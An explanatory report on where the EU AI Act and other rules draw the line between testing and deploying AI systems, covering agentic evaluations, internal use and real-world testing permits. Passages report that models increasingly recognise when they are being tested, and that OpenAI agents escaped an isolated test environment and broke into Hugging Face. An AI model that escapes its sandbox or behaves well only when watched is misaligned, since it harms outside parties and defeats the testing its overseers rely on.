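# Where regulation draws the line between testing an AI system and deploying it

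## What counts as testing and what counts as deployment

Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) treat a system differently depending on whether its developer is still testing it or has deployed it. In ordinary speech, testing is trying a thing out to learn how it behaves, and deployment is putting it to work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, defines deployment similarly, as putting a system "into operational use" and making it available to users in the real world.

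A statute has to be more precise, because a company needs to know on which day its duties begin. The European Union's AI Act, the laws of California, New York and Illinois on frontier models (general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations), and the permit rules for autonomous vehicles all separate testing from deployment, but they use different facts to do so.

### Why there is a line at all

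A developer makes many versions of a system and throws most of them away. If each version needed a published risk assessment, the developer would spend much of its effort documenting versions that no one will ever use. Some of those assessments would also be guesswork, because nobody yet knows what the finished product will do or who will buy it. Legislators have usually assumed, too, that these experiments put few outsiders at risk. Once the system reaches people who had no part in building it, they rely on it without being able to inspect it, and its errors can lose them money or harm their health.

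For frontier models, the duties at stake are fairly uniform. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules, some in force, some proposed and some voluntary. It finds that all nine call on developers to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce the model's risks. Many add a duty to report incidents. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that this duty exists because AI companies know far more about the technology and its dangers than governments do, and may be reluctant to disclose what went wrong.

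Some of these duties begin before release. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines European and American rules and concludes that obligations attach mainly when a company releases a system to outsiders. It traces this to assumptions that lawmakers took from product regulation: that development and deployment happen at separate times, that risk comes from use outside the company, and that duties attach at market entry. By contrast, US drug companies must submit trial protocols and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site at nuclear facilities. The comparison with drugs is limited, though, because a clinical trial has to expose people outside the company to an unproven product, whereas a developer can put questions to a chatbot on its own computers without exposing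 anyone.

### Four facts that can draw the line

A legislature can distinguish testing from deployment by who receives the system. Use within the developer's own organization counts as testing, and deployment begins when the developer sells or releases the system to others. Outsiders can easily check this, because a sale or launch leaves evidence. But this criterion doesn't cover people who never receive the system but are affected by it.

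A rule based on purpose comes closest to what people mean by "test". A mechanic is testing a customer's car when driving it round the block to listen to the brakes, but not when driving it to fetch lunch. The drawback is that applying the rule requires finding out why someone acted, and people often have more than one reason, as when the mechanic listens to the brakes and picks up lunch on the same drive.

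Regulation can also draw the line by where the system runs. A firework maker may set off rockets on a private range, but the same rockets would endanger a crowd in a town square. Of the four facts, place is the most closely connected to who might get hurt. This criterion works better for fireworks and vehicles than for software, because software running in the developer's building can act on a machine in another country.

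Regulators can also draw the line by permit, so that the same vehicle on the same road falls under testing or deployment rules depending on which permit its operator holds. California took this approach for autonomous vehicles, with rules for testing in 2014 and separate rules for deployment in 2018, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Resolution No. 26-16* (2025). Permits give certainty about which rules apply and let an authority put conditions on the test itself, but someone has to run the permit office and know enough to choose sensible conditions.

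Statutes combine these facts. For example, the state frontier laws start from the recipient and make an exception based on purpose, while the EU AI Act uses recipient, purpose and place in different provisions.

A delivery robot shows how the four can conflict. The City of Boston says the most common models look like "little coolers on wheels" and travel slowly along pavements and roads, steering with cameras and sensors. Suppose the maker's engineers take one out on a public pavement to see how it handles kerbs and pushchairs.

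| Fact | The robot on the pavement | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The maker's staff operate it, and no customer has one | Testing |
| Purpose | The engineers want to find faults | Testing |
| Place | A public street, among people who never agreed to take part | Deployment |
| Permission | Depends on what the city has issued | Testing, if the maker holds a testing permit |

The answers depend on small details of the example. If the engineers load the robot with a volunteer's groceries, its purpose is mixed. If the volunteer pays, the maker arguably has a customer, although the customer receives a delivery and the maker keeps the robot.

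San Francisco issues permits for testing delivery robots on its pavements for research and development, under terms set out in San Francisco Public Works' *Autonomous Delivery Devices*. A permit covers up to three robots and lasts at most 180 days, with up to two extensions of 90 days. The maker may test only in certain industrial zones, away from streets with a record of serious injuries, and a human operator must stay within 30 feet of the robot. Any interested party may appeal against a permit to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, within ten days of the decision. A city can therefore classify an activity as a test and still impose duties that protect the people it might affect, although many laws make such duties depend on the classification.

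Everyday usage of "deployed" is looser. *Self-driving delivery robots begin exploring the sidewalks of Arlington* (Egitto, 2026) says the robot company Avride had "deployed" at least one robot when it began mapping the streets of Arlington, Virginia, in April 2026, although the county expected this initial phase to last only about two weeks. The word fits in that the robot was operating on public streets, but mapping them looks more like preparation.

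### Agents and the places where developers test them

These facts seldom conflict for a chatbot that only answers questions, because its developer can test it without affecting anything outside the company. An AI agent is harder to contain. Bengio and colleagues use "agent" to mean a system that pursues a goal with little or no human oversight by using tools and acting on its surroundings, for instance by creating files, taking actions on the web or handing tasks to other agents. Developers turn a language model into an agent by adding software that carries out the actions the model outputs and feeds the results back to it.

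*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines an evaluation as a test that gives an AI an input and applies grading logic to its output. The simplest kind has one question, one answer and one grade. In an agentic evaluation, the model receives a task and a set of tools, then acts and observes the results, perhaps over many rounds. The grader then checks what has changed. If an agent says it has booked a flight, for example, the grader checks whether the database holds a reservation. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes testers doing the same with email, reading the logs of a mock mail server instead of asking the model whether it sent the message. An agentic evaluation therefore lets a system cause effects, and whether those effects can hurt anyone depends on what the tools are connected to.

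Models under test usually connect to a copy of real systems. An isolated test environment is a set of computers set up so that the model cannot reach anything beyond them. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, recommends cutting the agent off from outside files, networks and passwords, and imitating the online services it would otherwise call. Testers can then watch an agent try to delete records or transfer money without risking real records or money. The survey also describes "mock worlds" of synthetic websites, company documents and emails, where testers plant hazards such as secrets the agent should not reveal. After each trial, testers wipe the environment and set it up again.

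A live network consists of computers that people or firms are using, and nobody can wipe it and start again. Some legitimate tests still take place on live networks. In a penetration test, security experts simulate an attack on a computer system, often one in daily use, to find its weak points. The experts are authorised to do this, unlike an AI agent that happens to reach a stranger's server.

The word "sandbox" has two unrelated meanings. Engineers use it for an isolated test environment, where a model can be tested without any regulator knowing about it. In law, a regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a regulator supervises the development or testing of a product, which may be serving real customers at the time.

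Isolation has scientific advantages as well as safety ones. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) tested agents in a synthetic environment because real online services add noise that nobody can control. Customers, however, will use the agent amid that noise. Results before deployment therefore often fail to predict behaviour afterwards, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. They cite an experiment in which models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can also differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and recommends testing models in all the setups developers intend them for.

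Another reason to make tests realistic is that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues, which means that a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after deployment. If an agent can recognise a fake mail server, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it would behave with a real one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a submission to a US government consultation in which the AI company Perplexity urged research on how agents interact in realistic environments instead of static test suites.

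None of this justifies testing on strangers' computers, since a good enough copy would serve. But a convincing copy of the internet is expensive to build, and switching a test from the copy to the real internet can take very little work. In some test environments, researchers can connect a live online service without rewriting the rest of the test, which *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* presents as a convenience. The same evaluation can therefore go from isolated to connected within a day.

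### Evaluation, internal use and public release

Evaluation is an activity aimed at learning something about a system, and it need not end at launch. Bengio and colleagues' definition covers assessments "before or after deployment". A developer may go on evaluating a chatbot for as long as people use it.

Internal use means that the developer puts its own model to work. Kwon and Casper call this internal deployment and distinguish it from development because the system is already performing tasks and generating value, though only inside the organisation. An agent that writes its developer's production code is in internal use even if nobody outside the company ever uses it. The risks can differ from those of the public version. Companies often give their staff "helpful-only" models, which are designed to comply with any request, and an internal agent may have powers that no customer gets,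 such as changing experimental code or starting to train another model.

Releasing a model means making it available to others, either for download or through an interface. The release need not be public, as a developer can first supply the model to a few private customers.

One model can be in all three situations on the same day, and a single act can belong to two of them. Anthropic at first revised its coding agent, Claude Code, quickly in response to comments from employees and outside users, and added formal evaluations later. The employees who commented were using the product and testing it at the same time. Definitions of deployment also differ. Bengio and colleagues count internal use as a form of deployment, while the state frontier laws use the word only for making a model available to third parties. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it is still an open question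 whether the EU AI Act covers internal use.

An agentic evaluation can reach people outside the company even when it is only an evaluation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Arnold and Llerena recount. Such an event is part of a test if judged by recipient and purpose, but it takes place on someone else's property. Unlike the engineers with the delivery robot, who chose the pavement and could see who was walking on it, an agent's testers may find that it has reached a stranger's computer they did not choose. This can happen before the developer has given the product to anyone. Lawmakers who tied their main duties to deployment now have to decide whether such an event still counts as only a test.

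## What the EU AI Act leaves outside its scope before release

The EU AI Act draws the line at the point when a company places a system on the market or puts it into service, though it does not call this "deployment". For companies the Act covers, Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point, except for tests in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) separately excludes systems built only for science.

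These provisions have applied since 2 February 2025, and their wording has not changed as of December 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended many other parts of the Act, including other paragraphs of Article 2. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

### The companies in scope

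Under Article 2(1), the Act covers providers, whether or not they are in the EU. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and then places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. The Act also covers deployers in the EU, meaning people and organisations that use an AI system under their own authority for anything other than private purposes. Providers and deployers outside the EU are covered too if someone uses their system's output in the EU.

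A model is the trained network, and a system is the model together with the software that lets people use it or lets it act. Article 2(1) covers providers who place either one on the market, but it mentions putting into service only for systems. Much of the argument about developers' own use depends on this difference.

### The two events that end the testing stage

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines placing a system or general-purpose model on the market as first making it available on the Union market. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. A free trial that a company offers to the French public would therefore normally be on the market, even if the company calls it a beta.

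A provider puts a system into service when it supplies the system directly to a deployer for first use or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". A bank that builds a credit-scoring system for its own branches and never sells it still puts the system into service when staff start using it on loan applications.

The provider sets the intended purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so it partly decides what will count as first use. If those documents describe an agent for writing production code, an engineer who has it write production code is using it for its intended purpose, while one who runs it through practice problems to count its errors is probably still testing. The definition doesn't make clear how to classify an engineer who does both at once.

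### The exclusion for research, testing and development

Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on an AI system or model from the Act until the system or model is placed on the market or put into service. Recital 25, in the preamble that explains the articles, confirms that this exclusion covers work aimed at a product. It adds that the Act applies as usual once a system resulting from that work is released in either way.

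The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a page for general readers, describes the exempt work more loosely than Article 2(8), as research, development and prototyping before a system or model "is released on the market". It does not mention putting into service. A company relying on this summary could conclude that the Act covers nothing it does before a public launch, although the exclusion in Article 2(8) can end earlier.

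It is also unclear whether the exclusion covers all of development or only some of it, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary by Matteo Pistillo. Development includes planning and experimenting, training a base model on a large body of data, and refining it with further training. The word "any" in the exclusion favours the wider reading.

Other EU law still applies to excluded work, so a test on real customers' records has to comply with data protection rules. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions (Article 2(8), last sentence), which means temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Engineers can run a hiring tool on invented CVs without coming under the Act. If they try it on people applying for an actual job, the Act applies even before they sell or adopt the tool, and because hiring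 is a high-risk use, they have to meet the Act's conditions for such tests.

Parliament and Council kept the same dividing line when they added a prohibition in 2026. Since 2 December, the Act has banned certain systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to placing such a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. According to a recital in the Omnibus, the ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical capability to generate images. Under another recital, testers who check whether a system will produce child sexual abuse material can rely on a defence in national law for legitimate red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. They may need that defence because they continue testing after release, when Article 2(8) no longer protects them.

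### Systems built only for science

The exclusion in Article 2(6) still applies after someone starts using the system. It covers AI systems and models, and their output, if their makers built them specifically for scientific research and development and put them into service for nothing else. Unlike the exclusion in Article 2(8), it has no exception for real-world tests.

However, few systems will meet the condition. Under Recital 25, any other system used for research stays within the Act, so a university that analyses its data with a commercial chatbot is still covered. Nor is an AI company's general coding agent exempt because the company's researchers use it. Pistillo raises a harder case, in which a company builds a system purely for science on a general-purpose model that it also sells. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", and the "or" could mean that only one of them has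 to qualify.

The Act does not define scientific research, though Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research. This distinction is hard to apply to AI companies, whose research on models often ends up in a product. Pistillo looks for guidance in REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, which makes a similar distinction and exempts scientific research from some of its rules.

REACH defines scientific research as experiments, analysis or research under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Under European Chemicals Agency guidance, conditions are controlled if researchers take measures to limit the exposure of people and the environment. Product-oriented research is scientific development related to a product or the further development of a substance. The agency's examples include scaling up a production process in a pilot plant.

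Pistillo takes two criteria from this, the scale of the work and its purpose. Training a "model organism", a model given a deliberate flaw so that researchers can study it in the laboratory, would count as scientific on both criteria. So would much of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a model performs internally. Finding ways to use a company's chips more efficiently, or to train vulnerabilities out of its current systems, would be product-oriented.

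The comparison helps mainly with such easy cases. Software has no obvious equivalent of one tonne, and Pistillo points out that scientific projects can be enormous, as with the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. The EU's data protection regulation describes scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work, and does not mention scale. Purpose is also hard to establish, because a discovery about how models learn may be used in the next commercial model. Controlled conditions may transfer best, since a regulator can check whether a project exposed outsiders without deciding what counts as science.

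### A developer's use of its own system

Companies often use a model internally well before they sell it. OpenAI's staff had access to GPT-4 for six months before its release. Pistillo cites a 2026 estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. If internal use counts as "putting into service", the exclusion in Article 2(8) ends when staff start using the system. If it doesn't, the company can rely on the system for months before the Act applies.

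Unlike California's frontier-model law, the EU AI Act does not expressly mention internal use, so whether it applies depends on how regulators and courts read its more general wording. Pistillo sets out four ways in which a system in internal use could come under the Act. Suppose a San Francisco company gives a new coding agent to its own staff, some of whom work in Dublin.

The definition of "putting into service" includes supply "for own use in the Union". The Act does not define "supply", which Pistillo reads as making available. Pistillo also argues that if a company means a system for its own staff, then use by staff is the system's intended purpose. On this reading, the company puts the agent into service when it gives the Dublin engineers access. The argument follows the text closely, and there is no obvious reason why the Act would cover the bank's credit-scoring system but not an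 AI company's coding agent.

Internal use is harder to fit within the definition of "placing on the market". Other EU rules, including a 2023 regulation on products linked to deforestation, count use in a trader's own business as commercial activity. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also list use for "internal processes" among their examples of placing a model on the market. But people would not ordinarily say that a company had put a product on the market by giving it to its own employees. Pistillo concedes this, and also that counting internal use would leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

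A company that uses a system under its own authority is a deployer, and the Act covers deployers in the Union wherever the system comes from. The Dublin office might therefore bring the company within the Act. But the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices describe "use" as use at any moment after a provider has placed a system on the market or put it into service. If that is right, nobody can be a deployer before one of those events, and whether the Act applies again depends on the definition of putting into service.

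**Output used in the Union.** Even if only the San Francisco staff run the agent, the Act may apply when someone in the Union uses the agent's output, which includes content, predictions, recommendations and decisions. Pistillo's example is a company whose internal system does AI research abroad and whose European staff use the results. Read literally, the Act would apply even if the company sent only one piece of code to Dublin, though a court might hesitate to go that far.

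The main counter-arguments rely on the two exclusions. A company could argue that its in-house agent is a research tool under Article 2(6), or that trying the agent out on staff is a late stage of development under Article 2(8). Pistillo does not think either exclusion covers internal use in general. An agent that writes code for products has a purpose besides science, and Article 2(8) covers research on a system before it goes into service, not research that the system carries out afterwards.

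Pistillo concludes that the provisions can be read consistently. On this reading, the Act doesn't cover developing the agent, but it does cover using it inside the company, and a system built only for science remains exempt. Pistillo still calls the question open because the Act never clearly states that it covers internal use.

The Omnibus did not settle the question, but one of its changes slightly favours Pistillo's reading. It makes the AI Office, a part of the Commission, the only supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. That supervision extends to deployers "only when they are also the provider" or belong to the same group of companies as the provider. Parliament and Council evidently accepted that a company can be a deployer of its own system, but they may have been thinking of systems already on sale.

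Even if the Act does cover internal use, it imposes few duties on it for now. The Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent is unlikely to count as high-risk even after those dates.

Because of the postponement, some companies may also prefer internal use to count as putting a system into service. Under the amended Article 111, the requirements will not apply to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A private company that began screening its own job applicants in 2026 with a tool it built itself would therefore benefit from arguing that it had put the tool into service.

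### General-purpose models before release

The duties on general-purpose models are separate from those on systems. Providers of these models must generally document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). These duties are in Article 53, and Article 55 adds more for the most advanced models, those that pose "systemic risk". Xinhua reports that their providers must address cybersecurity risks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights.

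The EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose AI models generally begin when the provider places the model on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Recital 97 also ties the obligations to market placement.

One duty can arise before release. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission when a model reaches the threshold for systemic risk, or when the provider knows that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so a company may have to notify the Commission before the model has finished training.

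Internal use may also make the other duties apply earlier. Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive than stretching the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market". A model can do little in a company's daily work until engineers connect it to tools, which makes it part of a system. If the San Francisco company puts its coding agent into service by giving it to the Dublin staff, the model inside the agent also counts as placed on the market, and Article 53 applies.

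Under Recital 97, the Act's obligations for general-purpose AI models do not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties, as long as the rights of natural persons are not affected. A model that summarises staff meetings might qualify. A company whose model writes the code for its main product would struggle to argue that this process is not essential.

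Another weakness of the argument is that it relies on a recital. The EU's Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret a law's articles, but a recital cannot override an article. For models, Article 2(1) mentions only placing on the market, so a company could argue that Recital 97 adds a second trigger that the legislators left out of the article.

Pistillo answers partly by pointing to the consequences. If the Act covered systems in internal use except those built on general-purpose models, it would cover a company's own use of a specialised tool such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, but not the most capable agents. That would be an odd result for a law concerned with risk, though Pistillo acknowledges that it may be consistent with the lighter duties the Act places on providers of general-purpose models.

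The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI (2025) sets the most detailed expectations for models on their way to release. It is voluntary, and providers can use it to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. Its safety and security chapter treats the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk as covering "the entire model lifecycle", including development before the model is on the market. Signatories agree to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable, so they may have to stop a training run because of what they find partway through.

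Signatories also write a Model Report describing how they have used the model and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They outline how they intend to develop the model further over the next six months. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, so signatories have to evaluate their models for an ability that is most useful inside an AI company.

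The Code deals with training even though Article 2(8) excludes development. The two are compatible if the duties start at release but cover the model's whole history. A company that abandons a model without using or selling it has no duties under Article 55 for that model. If it releases the model, the Commission can ask how it assessed the risks during training, and by then it is too late to start assessing them. A developer that plans to release a model in the EU therefore has good reason to act during training as if the duties already applied.

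The Code has limited legal force. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through an implementing act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate. Providers may rely on a code it finds adequate, but signing one does not create a legal presumption that they comply.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. It gained that power on 2 August 2026, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The Commission can now demand documents and information from providers, evaluate their models, order corrective measures and impose fines.

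*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release and that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It is uncertain how early the Commission could evaluate a model. A model that its developer is still prototyping is not yet a general-purpose model under Article 3(63), so the developer might dispute the Commission's right to examine it.

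The Commission also has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Omnibus now requires that the AI Office have adequate resources, subject to the EU's budget procedure.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, infers that the AI Office now expects them to have prepared their documentation and either signed the Code or found another way to comply with its three chapters.

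The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. Before release, employees may be the only people who know how a company is using or testing a model. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from "a corporate blog post" and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Whether the exclusion in Article 2(8) or the duties in Article 55 apply to such an event is a separate question.

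## The EU permission for tests in real-world conditions

Under Article 60 of the EU AI Act, a company may test a high-risk AI system on real people before releasing it. The company must send a plan to a public authority, obtain participants' consent and keep to a time limit. If it does, the Act does not treat the test as a release. Article 60 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*.

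The protection comes from the definition of "testing in real-world conditions" in Article 3(57) of the amended Act, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Such a test takes place outside a laboratory or simulation and aims to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. It does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service, "provided that all the conditions" of Article 57, on regulatory sandboxes, or Article 60, on tests outside them, are met.

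Because of the word "all", a tester who registers the test a week late could lose this protection. The test would not automatically become a release, since an authority would still have to show that it fits the definition of putting into service. This would be easy to show for a hiring tool, because a developer who lends the tool to an employer for sorting applicants has supplied it to a deployer for first use. But the Act also lets authorities respond to a breach more mildly, such as by ordering changes to the test, so lawmakers probably did not expect every breach to turn a test into a release.

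### From plan to approval

Suppose a software firm has built a tool that ranks job applications and has so far tested it only on invented CVs. Article 2(8) excludes such testing from the Act. A supermarket chain now offers to try the tool on people applying for jobs in its shops.

The firm can use Article 60 because hiring is one of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. Providers and "prospective providers", such as this firm, may test under the article at any time before release, alone or with a partner that might later use the system. A tester from outside the EU must appoint a legal representative there. The article does not permit practices that the Act prohibits, and testers still need any ethical review that other laws require.

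The firm begins by writing a real-world testing plan, which the Act defines as a document describing the test's objectives, methods, location, timing and population, and how the tester will organise and monitor it. Article 60 requires the Commission to specify the plan's detailed elements in an implementing act (binding rules for applying a law), but as of December 2026 it appears not to have published even a draft. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) includes sandboxes in its headline list of priorities, but not testing plans. For now the firm has little more than the definition to work from, and one country's authority may expect a much fuller plan than another's.

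The firm submits the plan to the market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products on the market, in the country where the test will take place. The authority has to approve both the plan and the test. If it does not answer within 30 days, the firm may treat both as approved. Where national law does not allow approval by silence, the firm must wait for an authorisation. The 30-day rule stops an understaffed authority from holding up a test indefinitely, but it also means that a tool could start ranking real applicants before any official has read the plan.

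The Act is less clear about a company that builds a hiring tool on its own general-purpose model. Since the Omnibus, the AI Office supervises most such systems, and Article 75 requires their providers to report serious incidents to it. Article 60 still requires testers to submit their testing plan to the market surveillance authority "in the Member State", because Parliament and Council did not adapt the wording. The AI Office acts as the market surveillance authority for these systems, so it would presumably approve the plan.

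The firm must also register the test in an EU database under a unique identification number. Annex IX, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Information to be submitted upon the registration of high-risk AI systems*, requires testers to keep the entry up to date. Tests of systems for law enforcement, migration or border control go into a part of the database that the public cannot see.

Finally, the firm and the supermarket chain sign an agreement on who is responsible for what. The firm has to give the chain instructions for using the tool and tell it everything relevant to its decision to take part.

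### Consent and reversible results

Before any applicant takes part, the firm needs that person's informed consent. Article 61 requires it to explain, concisely and clearly:

- the nature and aims of the test, and any inconvenience it may cause;
- how the test will run and how long the applicant's part in it will last;
- the right to refuse, or to withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it;
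- how to ask for the tool's recommendation to be reversed or disregarded;
- the test's identification number and a contact for further information.

The consent must be dated, and the applicant gets a copy. It is separate from any consent to process personal data, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 141* explains, so the firm may need to ask for both. Applicants who withdraw can have their personal data deleted immediately, though withdrawing does not undo what the firm has already done in the test.

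Consent must also be freely given, which is hard to ensure when people are asked by a company they want to work for. Applicants may reasonably fear that refusing will make them look uncooperative. The chain could reduce this pressure by having someone outside the recruitment team collect the forms, so that recruiters never learn who refused.

The rule protects only "subjects", whom the Act defines as natural persons who participate in the test. If 60 of 100 applicants agree, the tool ranks those 60, and recruiters read the other 40 applications as usual. One of the 40 could still miss out on the job because the tool ranked one of the 60 highly. It is doubtful whether that person counts as a subject, even though the test affected them.

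There is an exception for law enforcement systems, which can be tested without the subjects' consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. The test and its outcome must then have no negative effect on the subjects, and the tester must delete their data afterwards.

Article 60 also requires that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. A recruiter can easily ignore a ranking, but reversing its effects is harder once the chain has hired someone else. To meet the condition, the chain would probably have to let recruiters review the rankings before it fills any post. Both companies must also assign qualified people with the necessary training and authority to oversee the test. Applicants who are vulnerable because of age or disability need appropriate protection.

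### Incidents, inspections and liability

A tester must report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority. The Act's definition includes death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also includes breaches of EU law obligations that protect fundamental rights. This part is the most relevant to a hiring tool because it could include unlawful discrimination against applicants.

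In addition to reporting, the tester must take immediate measures to reduce the harm. If it cannot, it must suspend the test until it can, or end it. It must also have a procedure for promptly recalling the system after ending a test, and it must tell the authority about any suspension and the final results.

Authorities can demand information and carry out unannounced inspections, on site or remotely. Article 76, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Supervision of Testing in Real World Conditions by Market Surveillance Authorities*, lets them suspend or end a test in their own country, or require the companies to change any part of it. They may do so after learning of a serious incident, including from a third party such as a rejected applicant, or if they have other grounds to think the conditions are not met. They must give reasons and explain how the tester can challenge the decision. These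 powers partly make up for approval by silence, since an authority that missed the 30-day deadline can still stop the test.

Article 60(9) makes the tester liable under EU and national law for any damage it causes during the test, even if the test was approved.

### The hiring test from start to finish

The dates below assume a country that allows approval by silence.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | The software firm submits its plan |
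| 10 February 2027 | The 30 days end without an answer, so the firm may treat the test as approved |
| 15 February 2027 | The firm registers the test and receives the number it must give to applicants |
| 22 February 2027 | The first applicants consent |
| 1 March 2027 | The tool ranks its first real applications |
| 10 May 2027 | Recruiters notice that it marks down people who took parental leave; the firm reports this and suspends the test |
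| 24 May 2027 | The firm has corrected the fault and resumes |
| 16 August 2027 | The firm notifies the authority that it needs more time, and explains why |
| 31 August 2027 | The first six months end |
| 2 December 2027 | The requirements for high-risk systems begin to apply to hiring tools |
| 29 February 2028 | The extended test must end |

A test may last only as long as its objectives require, up to six months, though the tester can extend it once by up to another six months. An extension requires a notification with an explanation, but no new approval. Article 60 does not specify whether time under suspension counts toward the limit, so the firm would be wise to assume that the two weeks in May do.

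If the supermarket chain keeps using the tool after February 2028, the firm will have put it into service. Because this happens after 2 December 2027, the tool must meet all the requirements for high-risk systems. If a rival had skipped the test and sold a similar tool in November 2027, the transitional rule in Article 111 would exempt the rival's existing design from those requirements. The firm's test does not qualify it for the same exemption, because a test that follows Article 60 does not count as putting the tool into service.

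Until December 2027, the AI Act requires more of a company that tests a hiring tool on consenting applicants than of one that sells the tool to employers straight away. This is because Parliament and Council delayed the requirements for high-risk systems but let Article 60's conditions for testing them start in August 2026. They also delayed Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, so a company might argue that Article 60 does not yet apply to any system. A court would probably reject that argument, because accepting it would make the August 2026 start date pointless.

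To benefit from the transitional rule, a tester might also argue that it had broken a condition of Article 60 and had therefore put its tool into service before the deadline. A recital in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, should defeat this argument, because it describes the exemption as covering systems that companies "lawfully" placed on the market or put into service before that date.

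### Testing inside a regulatory sandbox

The firm could instead apply to a regulatory sandbox, where it would agree a plan with the authority and work under its supervision for a limited time. This work could include a stage of testing on real applicants. Since the Omnibus, the sandbox plan incorporates any real-world testing plan, so the firm doesn't have to prepare two documents.

A sandbox gives the firm more help than Article 60 does. The authority advises the firm on how to meet the Act's requirements and afterwards writes an exit report, which other authorities must take "positively into account" when they check whether the system complies. If the firm keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it will not receive administrative fines under the Act for what it does in the sandbox, a protection Article 60 does not offer. The firm remains liable for damage to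 third parties in both settings.

Article 76 indicates that consent and reversibility are required for real-world tests inside sandboxes too, although the headings of Articles 60 and 61 refer to tests "outside" them. It tells authorities to verify compliance with Article 60 when they supervise a real-world test in a sandbox, and allows them to waive only the time limit and the condition on protecting vulnerable people. The second waiver is surprising. It is probably allowed because Article 58 already makes the authority agree on specific safeguards with each participant, so it can write suitable protection into the terms.

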